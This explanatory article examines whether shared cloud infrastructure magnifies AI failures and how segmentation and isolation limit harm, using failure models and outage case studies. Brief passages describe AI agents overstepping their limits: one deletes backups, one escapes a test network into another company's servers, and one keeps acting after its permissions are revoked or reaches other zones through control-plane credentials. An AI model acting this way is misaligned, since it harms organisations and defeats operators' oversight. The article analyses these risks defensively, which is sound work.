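# Does interconnected cloud infrastructure increase the danger from AI failure, and does network isolation reduce it?

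## Cloud interconnection, AI failure and isolation explained

In cloud computing, a provider rents out computing power, storage and software over a network to many customers who share its equipment. Hospitals, banks, energy companies and government departments now run much of their work on a few cloud platforms, and AI systems run there too. Some of these AI systems only produce text, while others are AI agents, which can use tools to act on computers, such as by editing files or starting and stopping machines.

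A shared platform gives an AI failure more places to spread, but it also lets customers who could never afford their own security and repair staff rely on a large provider's. People disagree about which effect is larger, and about how much organisations would gain by dividing their networks or disconnecting parts of them.

### The parts of a cloud platform

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a shared pool of machines, storage and networks that customers can draw on and release quickly, with little involvement from the provider's staff. The provider reassigns equipment as demand changes. Customers usually do not know exactly where their data is stored, though they may be able to choose a country or data centre. Some customers rent computing capacity and install their own operating systems,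 some rent a platform for building applications, and some rent a finished application such as web-based email. The provider controls the underlying equipment in all three cases.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, groups its data centres into availability zones and its zones into regions. Each zone has one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network links, and each region has at least three zones. According to AWS's guide to fault isolation (AWS, 2024), the zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough that one fire or flood should not strike two of them and close enough to copy data between them within milliseconds. Engineers also install updates in different zones at different times, so that a bad update does not hit them all at once. AWS counts 124 zones in 39 regions. Data stays in one region unless the customer copies it to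 another.

All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) recounts that when Amazon planned its second region, in Ireland, its engineers considered one seamless worldwide network with a single storage service. They decided to keep the regions separate because errors could otherwise spread between them and cause very large interruptions.

Two kinds of software run inside the regions. The data plane runs machines, stores files and answers requests. The control plane is the provider's software that creates, configures and authorises everything customers run. When a customer asks for a new virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical host with spare capacity, attaches a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the firewall rules. AWS considers control planes more likely to fail than data planes because they have more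 moving parts. It therefore designs the data plane to keep its last known settings and continue working when the control plane fails, a property it calls static stability.

The identity service must authorize every operation on the platform. AWS keeps the master record of accounts and permissions for all its commercial regions in one control plane in Northern Virginia, which sends read-only copies that each region uses to check requests. If a region loses contact with Virginia, its customers can still sign in and can obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours, but they may be unable to add, change or remove permissions. This design is sensible for an ordinary outage, but a misbehaving AI agent with valid credentials could keep working while its operators were unable to withdraw its permissions. They would have to stop it another way, such as by shutting down the machine it runs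 on.

Customers also share physical machines. *Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026), an account of one AWS database service by its engineers, reports that each machine typically handles traffic for thousands of customer workloads. The reason is economic, since unrelated customers rarely reach peak load at the same time and so need less spare capacity together than separately. For *n* similar and independent loads, the average total grows with *n* while the typical fluctuation grows only with √*n*, so a hundred workloads together need about a tenth of the proportional safety margin that one needs alone. This calculation depends on the loads being independent, but customers who share a component do not fail independently.

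Software keeps these neighbours apart. Brooker and colleagues use ordinary process boundaries where Amazon controls the code and has written it in a language that prevents common memory errors. For other code, including the open-source database engine, they use small virtual machines, each of which imitates a separate computer. An intruder who breaks through such a boundary could reach other customers' data. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, a 2023 report from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, notes that security researchers have found several bugs that make this possible and have complained that providers have no standard way of describing their separation methods.

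### Market shares and hidden dependence

Three companies receive most of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4 per cent each. The three leaders' combined share of 61 per cent was one point lower than a year earlier, while Google gained three points and AWS lost three. The market grew by 55 per cent over the same year, to $168 billion for the quarter. AI developers have begun to appear among the providers, with SpaceX, which bought xAI, at 3 per cent and Anthropic at 2. AI-specific services make up about a third of the market, according to Synergy figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

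These shares of spending do not show how many hospitals or payment systems depend on one provider, let alone on one component inside it. A manufacturer in Frankfurt and a city council in Sydney might each rent from AWS in their own region and have a recovery plan that involves creating new load balancers, the devices that spread traffic across machines. Creating one requires a new entry in Amazon's domain name system, the directory that turns names into network addresses, and the control plane for that directory is in Northern Virginia. In *Global services*, AWS lists more than a dozen services with this dependency, including databases and container systems, and advises customers to create spare resources in advance. A fault in Virginia could block both recovery plans, though it would not affect the systems already running. Analysts at theCUBE Research blamed shared systems of this sort for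 the AWS outage of October 2025.

A company can also depend on a cloud provider through a supplier. When a storm cut power to an AWS data centre in 2012, websites hosted by Heroku failed because Heroku was an AWS customer. Buying from two providers does not always remove the dependence, because Microsoft's identity service often handles sign-in for other companies' applications, including Salesforce and AWS. DFRLab calls this pattern compounded dependence. Its clearest example is a Google outage in December 2020, when an error in allocating storage to one user-identification service made Gmail, YouTube and Google Drive inaccessible worldwide for about 45 minutes and also took home thermostats offline. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault disables many systems at once because they all depend on the same component.

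### Four routes from AI failure to harm

An AI model can itself be the shared component. Suppose a hospital group and a customs office use the same hosted model to read forms, and a faulty update makes it drop digits for both on the same morning. The errors may go unnoticed for longer than an outage would, because the service still responds on time and every system around it appears healthy. Network barriers do little to stop these errors, since they arrive over a connection that both customers want. A second model, or staff who can still read the forms, would help.

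An agent can also cause harm by doing its assigned job badly. For example, an agent told to cut storage costs could delete a company's backups along with its unused files. The platform would allow this if the agent's account had permission to delete both, because the identity service only checks whether a request is authorised. How much the agent can destroy depends on its permissions.

A third possibility is an attacker who uses AI as a tool. For example, a criminal group could direct a model to look for exposed passwords at hundreds of companies and try each one on that company's cloud accounts. The group chooses the targets and the aim, while the model may make the attack faster and make it practical to attack more victims at once. After the break-in, the damage depends on lateral movement, which is the attacker's spread from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation.

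In the remaining case, nobody has told the AI system to attack. An agent confined to a test network finds a way out and enters another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The victim may find this hard to tell from a criminal attack, because the methods can be identical. It can also be hard to distinguish from an authorised agent's mistake, because operators often grant wider permissions than they mean an agent to use. An action can therefore be permitted according to the platform's records even though the operators would have forbidden it.

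### What isolation means

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. An air gap means that a system has no network connection to outside networks. Compartmentalisation splits data, credentials and authority so that no single account or system holds them all.

Segmentation and air gaps restrict where traffic can go, which matters most against an intruder, human or artificial, who is trying to move through the network. Compartmentalisation restricts what an account can do after it has connected, so it also limits an authorised agent that makes a mistake. AWS applies compartmentalisation on a large scale by grouping its regions into partitions, with one for the commercial regions, one for China and one for the US government. Each partition has its own identity service, so credentials from one do not work in another.

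Several narrower measures go with them:

- Microsegmentation carries the division down to the single machine, application or process.
- A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in one direction only.
- Egress control limits which outside destinations a system may contact and how much it may send.
- Zero trust is a design in which the system checks every request, whatever part of the network it comes from.

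Every form of isolation has drawbacks. A machine behind an air gap cannot use a hosted AI model or download its own security updates. Staff must carry the updates in by hand, and if they fall behind, the machine keeps known weaknesses that an intruder could use once inside.

### The dispute and the three questions

Commuri (2026), in *The State as Tenant*, an entry for a student essay prize at Cambridge, argues that governments which rent from a few cloud providers have handed over part of their capacity to govern. Commuri scores a state's exposure by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of its essential functions on commercial clouds, the largest provider's share of its cloud estate, and the difficulty of moving elsewhere. Denmark scores 0.38 and India 0.06. The scores are rough estimates, but multiplying the three factors reflects the reasonable idea that heavy use of one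 provider is far less dangerous for a state that could really leave.

The essay's statistical evidence is weaker. Commuri observes that between 2020 and 2025 the three leading providers' market share rose from about 58 to 63 per cent while yearly hours of significant outage rose from about 80 to more than 150, and treats the connection as structural. Two measures rising together over five years cannot establish that, especially when cloud use was also growing steeply.

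Defenders of central providers compare the cloud with what customers would otherwise have, which for a small hospital may be a server room with one part-time administrator. DFRLab worries about dependence on the largest providers but accepts that they offer stronger security features than many small customers could build, and it does not recommend a return to self-run systems. It describes opinion on whether cloud or self-run systems are safer on average as far from settled. When a provider's engineers correct a shared fault, they also correct it for every customer, whereas a thousand separate systems with the same flaw would each need repair. Amazon's engineers, describing their own system, say that their database can survive the loss of an entire region. Few customers could attempt such a design themselves.

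Much of this disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. One is how often failures occur. Expert staff and tested software should make them rarer, but a platform that holds thousands of customers' data is also a more attractive target.

The reach of a fault or intruder is the set of systems it can affect from its starting point, which engineers often call the blast radius. Suppose a hundred offices each run a server that is down one day in a hundred. On an average day, one office is out of action. If they all move to a platform that is down one day in five hundred, the average falls to a fifth of an office, but when the platform is down, all hundred stop together. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the offices do and whether they can stand in for one another. It might be for shops but not for ambulance dispatch centres.

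Finally, reliance on a cloud provider affects how long recovery takes. A large provider can put more engineers on a fault, but its customers cannot see the cause or repair it themselves. The provider's own tools may also depend on the system that has failed. DFRLab describes a 2019 Google outage in which a configuration error congested the company's network and slowed the management tools that engineers needed to clear the congestion. The disruption lasted for hours.

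## Mathematical models of shared and divided systems

### Average loss and simultaneous loss

Suppose 100 organisations run their own servers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year, independently of the others. On average, two of them fail each year. The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which is effectively zero. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is only about 1 in 29,000.

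Suppose that all 100 move to one shared platform with better engineers and a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. The expected number of failures per year falls to 100 × 0.002, or 0.2, a tenth of what it was. But the yearly chance of losing all 100 at once rises from practically nothing to 0.2 per cent. Over 30 years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 6 per cent.

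An organisation considering only its own risk would choose the platform, because that risk falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A government may care more about the chance of losing all 100 at once. If two hospitals lose their records systems, neighbouring hospitals can take some of their patients, but no hospital could do this if all 100 lost their systems on the same day.

One way to include this is to let harm grow with the square of the number of organisations that are down, so that losing ten at once is a hundred times as bad as losing one. The average yearly harm is then about 6 units with separate servers and 20 with the shared platform. The platform would need a failure rate below about 0.06 per cent to do as well as the separate servers. This result depends on the choice of squaring. If harm is instead proportional to the number of organisations that are down, the average yearly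 harm with the platform is a tenth of that with separate servers.

A provider can also divide the platform into ten copies with ten customers each. If each copy fails independently at 0.2 per cent a year, the expected number of customer failures stays at 0.2, but the average squared harm falls to about 2, which is lower than in either of the other arrangements. Cloud providers hope for a similar benefit when they divide a service into cells. They lose much of it if all ten copies receive the same faulty update or rely on the same identity service.

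The separate servers may not be independent either, and they give little protection against simultaneous failure if they are all alike. If a tenth of their 2 per cent risk comes from a flaw in software that all 100 organisations use, and that flaw disables all of them together, the chance of losing everyone at once is 0.2 per cent, the same as on the shared platform. The organisations also still face their individual failures.

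### The monoculture debate

A country that plants one variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease, as Ireland did in the 1840s. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argued that software carries a similar risk. If most computers run the same operating system, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can use that flaw against all of them. The report named Microsoft as the largest creator of such monocultures.

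The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common products suffer more from viruses and worms. Attackers prefer to target them because they offer more victims, and an infection spreads quickly because the next machine it reaches is likely to run the same product.

Bradner (2004) estimated that if an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code, a flaw in one would put only about 10 per cent of its machines at risk. But Bradner thought the idea was of little practical use, because it would be nearly impossible to find more than three suitable systems.

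Schneier (2010), one of the seven authors, later expressed doubts about the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, and that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims. Variety also costs money, because staff have to learn how to protect each system, and Schneier considered one system set up by experts far safer than two set up by people with less expertise. He still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he thought protecting the systems already in use was more important.

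Schneier also observed that a mixed network can be easier to enter, because an intruder needs a flaw in only one of its systems. Suppose each operating system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. An organisation that runs one system has a 10 per cent chance that all its machines are exposed. If it runs two systems whose flaws are independent, the chance that all are exposed falls to 1 per cent, but the chance that at least some are exposed rises to 19 per cent. Running two systems is better only if an intruder who gets into one machine cannot easily move to the rest.

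Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, considered how attackers would react to a monoculture and concluded that the conventional view of it was misleading. (Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is a different person from Schneier.) The two had organised a workshop in October 2007 because the US Air Force wanted nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three kinds:

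- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how an administrator or user has set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks exploit the confidence that one machine places in another. Variety makes these worse, because it gives the intruder more kinds of weakness to choose from when looking for a first machine.

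The workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm it. They therefore supported the Air Force's plan, but they expected attackers to switch to technology attacks once the easy configuration mistakes were fixed. To counter those attacks, they proposed varying the software automatically. Windows Vista, for example, already placed parts of the operating system at random locations in memory, so an attack written for one machine's layout would often crash another machine instead of taking it over. This protection works only some of the time, and because a crash is still an outage, it suits an office that fears file theft better than an ambulance dispatch centre.

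A cloud platform has both the advantage and the weakness of a monoculture. Its experts can prevent many configuration mistakes, but its customers share the software that separates their virtual machines. Schneider's 2008 report warned that an attacker who compromised such software could control every server that relied on it. Changing the memory layout would not help customers who share a hosted AI model, because it does not vary the model's mistakes.

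### The reproduction number

A shared flaw can strike many machines at the same moment, but an intruder or a worm usually has to move from one to the next. Epidemiologists describe spread of this sort with the reproduction number, R. On a network, R is the average number of further computers that each compromised computer goes on to compromise. If each can reach *n* others, and each attack succeeds with probability *p*, then

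R = *n* × *p*

When R is above 1, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last. When R is below 1, the infection dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) computers, including the first.

In a flat network (one with no internal divisions) of 1,000 computers, each computer can reach the other 999. If 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, each compromised computer infects about 5 others, so R is about 5. One compromised computer then leads to about 5 more, then 25, then 125. Unless someone intervenes, the infection will probably reach nearly the whole network.

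Suppose the administrators now divide the network into 20 zones of 50 computers, and each computer can reach the 49 others in its zone and 10 outside it. Each computer is as easy to compromise as before, but R falls to 59 × 0.005, or about 0.3, and an infection reaches an average of 1.4 computers.

This protection depends on the success rate staying low. If an attacker can adapt to each target and succeed 5 per cent of the time, R rises to about 3 and the infection spreads again. Removing all the links between zones would still leave R at about 2.5 inside the first zone, so the attacker would probably take over most of that zone but could not reach the others.

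The administrators may not have to remove every link. In the worst case, the attacker takes all 50 computers in a zone and tries every link leading out of it. The original design has 500 such links, and with a 5 per cent chance of success on each, about 25 attacks would succeed. If the administrators keep fewer than 20 links leading out of the zone, fewer than one attack would succeed on average, and spread from zone to zone tends to die out.

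Segmentation lowers *n*, and using a variety of products lowers *p*. If only a fifth of the computers in the flat network run the product the attacker can exploit, R falls from 5 to 1. An attacker who can exploit every product cancels this benefit but still has to get through the barriers between zones. The success rates in these examples are invented, but researchers have begun to measure how an AI-driven worm spreads on test networks.

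### Networks with hubs

The examples above give every computer the same number of links. Many real networks instead have a few hubs with very many links, while the large majority of nodes have only a few. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared the two patterns on simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random, to imitate accidents, or from most to least connected, to imitate an attack. After each removal, they measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

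Randomly removing 5 per cent of the nodes did not change this distance in the network with hubs, because most of the nodes removed had few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. This network broke into many separate pieces once about the most connected 18 per cent of its nodes were gone. The evenly connected network held together until about 28 per cent of its nodes were gone, and random and deliberate removals had nearly the same effect on it.

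Albert and colleagues then repeated the test on a map of the Internet's 6,209 component networks. Removing a random 2.5 per cent did not change the average distance between networks, but removing the most connected 2.5 per cent, about 155 networks, more than tripled it. When about 3 per cent of the most connected networks were removed, the Internet map broke into isolated pieces. A large cloud provider resembles a hub, so the result suggests that a system built around a few providers could withstand most accidents but be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

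That conclusion needs some caution. In the random case every node is equally likely to fail, whereas a large provider can spend more on preventing failures than a small company can. The simulated attacker has a complete map of the network and removes each hub without difficulty. The method also covers only the pattern of links, as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, acknowledges. In a real network, traffic from a lost hub moves elsewhere and may overload other nodes, so even an accidental failure could do more damage than the simulation suggests.

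Hubs also affect how infections spread. In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied a model in which infected computers recover but can catch the same virus again. Its spreading rate, λ, is the rate at which an infection crosses a link divided by the rate at which computers recover. In an evenly connected network where each computer has six links, R is roughly 6λ, so a virus with λ below about one-sixth dies out. They also found, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, that evenly connected networks have a threshold below which a virus dies out.

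In a very large network with hubs, they found no threshold at all. A virus that rarely crosses any one link can still persist, because a hub gives it so many chances. But it may infect very few computers at a time. For a network with an average of six links, the share infected is approximately

2*e*^(−1/(3λ))

which gives about 7 per cent when λ is 0.1 and only 0.3 per cent when λ is 0.05. This fitted a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many types had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software could usually remove a new virus within days or weeks of the first report, and yet they infected only a tiny fraction of the world's computers.

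Protecting hubs is worth more than protecting the same number of ordinary computers. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of applications, describes one model of a growing network in which immunising 20 per cent of the hubs prevented infection. For a company that uses the cloud, the equivalent might be to protect its sign-in service and its administrators' accounts before dividing up its ordinary workstations.

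### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks, A and B, in which every node relies on one partner in the other network. A failure then develops in steps:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
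2. The losses break A into pieces. Nodes outside the largest piece stop working, and so do their partners.
3. The new losses in B cut off further nodes there, which stop their partners in A.
4. This continues back and forth until no more nodes fail.

A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large working part until 75 per cent of its nodes have failed. For two such networks that depend on each other, the limit is about 39 per cent, according to a formula derived by Buldyrev and colleagues. Just before that point, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves almost none working.

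The suddenness of this collapse may matter more than the lower limit. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) notes that single networks break down gradually and interdependent ones abruptly. Operators of a single network could see it deteriorating and intervene, while operators of interdependent networks might see little wrong until shortly before they failed.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which protect a single network against accidental failures, make coupled networks weaker. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so losing that node disables the hub. A cloud customer could face a similar problem if a major service relied on an obscure internal one.

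The model makes the harsh assumption that every node has exactly one partner and stops at once without it. But hospitals have generators, and AWS's static stability keeps customers' machines running when the control plane fails. A later paper by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), found that weakening the dependence between two networks can change the collapse from abrupt to gradual. Backup power or a local copy of essential data could therefore help an organisation considerably, even if it still needed the cloud for most of its work.

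### A simulation of segmentation choices

Administrators cannot use any of these models to decide where to put the barriers. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built simulations to help with that decision. In *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues (2017) noted that advice on segmentation generally came from expert judgement, because tests on full-sized working networks were too expensive. They examined both separating parts of a network that do different jobs and restricting communication between individual workstations.

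Wagner and colleagues' simulation has three levels. The first, a test environment, uses data on real software flaws to estimate how likely an attacker is to enter each zone. The second models how the infection spreads between machines inside the zone while defenders periodically clean them. The third represents a military centre that plans flights, where three users pass work through a chain of databases. If an attacker compromises a machine in the chain, the work waits until someone restores that machine. This let Wagner and colleagues measure delays to the centre's work as well as the number of infected machines.

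Inside a zone, the number of infected machines after time *t* is

I(*t*) = I(0) × *e*^(β*Nt*)

where I(0) is the number infected at the start, β is the rate of spread and *N* is the number of machines in the zone. Because *N* is in the exponent, the size of the zone has a large effect. If one infected machine in a zone of 100 would become 81 in a certain time, one in a zone of 25 would become only 3. This assumes that an infection spreads faster when it has more machines within reach. That is reasonable for a worm that attacks everything it finds, but less so for a person who works on one target at a time.

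In a follow-up, *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues developed a program that searches for good network designs. It starts with one design, then splits or merges zones, changes the connections between them, or alters how often staff install patches and clean machines. It scores each new design on security, cost and interference with the organisation's work. It keeps any improvement and sometimes accepts a worse design to avoid getting stuck.

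One example network has four zones. Three connect to the Internet but not to each other, and the fourth connects only to those three. An outside attacker must therefore exploit at least one more piece of software to reach the fourth zone, which gives the defenders more time to patch and clean.

A simplified version of their security model shows that dividing a network can reduce how much of it attackers control without reducing how often they break in. Suppose that a network runs six programs that face the Internet, that attackers break in through each one once every 120 days on average, and that staff clean the network every 10 days on average. Attackers then control the whole network about a third of the time. If the administrators split it into three separate zones with two programs each, attackers control any particular zone only about a seventh of the time. But they control at least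 one zone about 37 per cent of the time, slightly more than they controlled the undivided network.

The weak point in applying this method is the score for interference with work. Wagner and colleagues observe that many organisations do not know which machines and programs their work depends on. Those organisations therefore cannot reliably estimate how much work a new barrier would disrupt.

### Attackers who learn and choose

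The Lincoln Laboratory models treat break-ins as random events with steady average rates, and the simple formula for R gives every attack the same chance of success. But a human intruder or a capable AI agent can use what it learns from one attack in the next. Suppose that 30 servers in a zone share an administrator's password, and that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The expected number of compromised servers is 1.5, the same as for 30 independent attacks with a 5 per cent chance each. With the shared password, however, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of getting no servers and a 5 per cent chance of getting all 30. The value of R is the same in both cases, but a very large loss is much more likely when the servers share a password.

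R also gives every computer equal weight, so an infection could have an R below 1 and still reach the one machine that matters. An attacker who wants to delete a company's backups needs only one route to the backup server, and may leave hundreds of other machines alone. If the route has three steps and each succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the chance of completing it is 1 in 8,000. If the attacker can raise the chance of each step to 50 per cent by trying different methods, the chance of completing the route rises to 1 in 8.

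Another difficulty is that a map of network links may leave out permissions. An AI agent in one zone might be unable to send traffic to another, yet hold credentials that let it ask the cloud's control plane to create a machine there. In these models, that permission counts as a link, so administrators who count only network connections would underestimate R.

Learning takes repeated attempts, however, and attempts can give an intruder away. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), a study funded by the US Navy, found that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting intruders. The study used real-world data to validate its statistical model, but describes these findings as the result of initial explorations. An intruder who succeeds 5 per cent of the time fails about 19 times for each success, and barriers that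 force more attempts give defenders more failures to notice. Those failures help only if someone is monitoring for them and can respond before the intruder gets through.

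## The record of cloud outages

Outages are natural experiments in common-mode failure. Several times since 2024, faults have shut down hospital records, payment systems and airline desks on the same day, something no researcher could do deliberately. Engineers can then trace which systems depended on the failed component, how far the fault spread and why the spare equipment did not take over.

Outages are a poor guide to how an attacker or a persistent AI agent would behave. Either one, unlike a faulty file, could delete the backups first and look for another way in after engineers remove it. The cases below therefore give evidence about how far failures spread and how systems recover when nobody is trying to make things worse.

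### Faults copied to every region

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system and watches for intruders. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a small file of new detection rules. The rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read from invalid memory and Windows crashed. Many machines restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. According to Commuri, about 8.5 million devices failed, which grounded flights, froze hospital systems and halted financial settlement.

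CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that crashed on startup could not download the correction. Staff often had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Standby machines were little help because they usually ran the same software. Some customers stayed a version behind on CrowdStrike's programs, but that precaution did not cover rule files like this one. Many of the affected machines were in customers' own offices and server rooms, so the danger came from identical software and not only from shared platforms.

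Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the part of its control plane that checks requests against customers' quotas and policies. Engineers had added new code two weeks earlier, one region at a time, so that any fault would show up while it was still local. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. According to Google's explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), a new policy with blank fields entered the database at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and the database copied it worldwide within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had built a switch to turn the new code off but had not added the usual control for turning new features on gradually, according to its report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced.

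The failure disrupted more than 50 Google Cloud services. It also affected Gmail, Google Drive, Spotify and some services of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites (TechRadar, *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) first said the outage lasted three hours, while BTW Media (2025) reports nearly seven and a half. Most regions recovered within two hours, but an overloaded database delayed recovery in one region in the central United States.

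A customer with copies of an application in five Google regions would have had the same fault in all five. Machines already running were not directly affected, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, but customers could have trouble creating new machines or changing routes, which many recovery plans require.

On 29 October 2025 a configuration change disabled much of Azure Front Door, the Microsoft network that directs web traffic to the company's services and customers' sites. Microsoft later explained that the faulty settings had passed its automatic checks because servers began crashing only some minutes after receiving them. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a notice to customers, dates the disruption from 15:45 UTC to 00:05 the next day. Outlook and Copilot had problems, and Microsoft warned that Teams might not supply location data for emergency calls. According to Boston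 University's *RESOLVED* (2025), engineers deliberately restored traffic slowly because a sudden return could have overloaded the services behind Front Door. Front Door is itself a tool for redirecting traffic around failures, so customers needed a second route that did not pass through it.

Cloudflare's own network failed three weeks later, on 18 November, and Siers (2025), in *How Better Governance Can Mitigate Future Digital Outages*, counted thousands of affected institutions. The sequence began when Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database:

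1. A routine query began to return duplicate rows.
2. A file built from that query doubled in size. It listed the features that a machine-learning model uses to tell human visitors from automated ones.
3. Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network, as it did every few minutes.
4. The traffic software had a fixed limit on the number of features, and it crashed when the file exceeded the limit.

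At first, good and bad versions of the file alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the last problems ended after nearly six. The file existed because of the machine-learning model, but an error in the model's output did not cause the outage.

CrowdStrike's rules, Google's policy, Microsoft's settings and Cloudflare's feature list were all data rather than new programs. Companies had learned to release programs in stages but still had faster channels for small files. A company that hosts an AI model could repeat the mistake by sending a new safety filter or set of instructions to all its customers at once.

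### Faults that spread through the spare equipment

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in the Northern Virginia region in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which load balancers should receive the database's traffic, and a program called the Enactor enters the plan in the domain name directory. AWS runs an independent copy of the Enactor in each of three zones so that updates continue if one fails.

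Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of these copies interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, wrote its old plan over the new one.
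4. The second Enactor was by then clearing out old plans. It deleted this one, which removed every network address for the region's main database entry.

The deletion blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the directory in just over two and a half hours. But the whole event lasted 14 and a half hours because other services had fallen behind in the meantime.

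The software that manages AWS's physical servers had to check in with each one every few minutes, which required DynamoDB. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers restricted new work and restarted the management machines, and by 5:28 a.m. the software had reconnected to every server.

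New virtual machines then started without working network connections because another system had its own backlog. Automatic health checks on load balancers began to fail even when the equipment behind them was working, and the failover system took healthy capacity out of service. Errors eased when engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m.

Some of AWS's barriers worked. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, as the principle of static stability requires, and customers with copies of their database tables in other regions could use them. But some customers elsewhere could not sign in to the management console, and for about an hour and a half users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries with a common type of credential in any region. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but still locked customers out, because engineers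 had prepared for a supporting system that failed to respond, and this one returned incorrect results. Outside AWS, the failure disrupted the Signal messaging service for hours, as heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported.

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 lasted longer and also spread through a system meant to keep services running. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, receives traffic through gateway servers. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a change on these servers that contained a defect. Under certain kinds of load, processes inside a server queued for the same lock until the server stopped responding. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly older machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe.

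About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams moved from a second gateway system to the one that served Exchange. About 14 per cent of that system's capacity was out of service, and North American traffic was approaching its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as normally safe. It attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, although Microsoft had earlier attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before.

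When servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent their work to the others. If 14 of every 100 servers stop and traffic stays the same, each of the other 86 carries about 1.16 times its usual load. If another 20 stop, the remaining 66 each carry about 1.5 times their usual load and are more likely to hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the affected servers were unresponsive. Microsoft divides its gateways into partitions that should contain such a failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working, and the overload spread between regions.

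Repairs were slow because engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Servers that returned too soon met a backlog of requests and failed again. Microsoft Teams recovered earlier than Exchange because it could switch to other gateways and Exchange could not. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) puts the disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes, but 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that some customers had partial or intermittent access.

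In Britain the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. Courts in the Philippines and Singapore also had problems. As part of its response, Microsoft plans to increase isolation through smaller failure zones and partitioned gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

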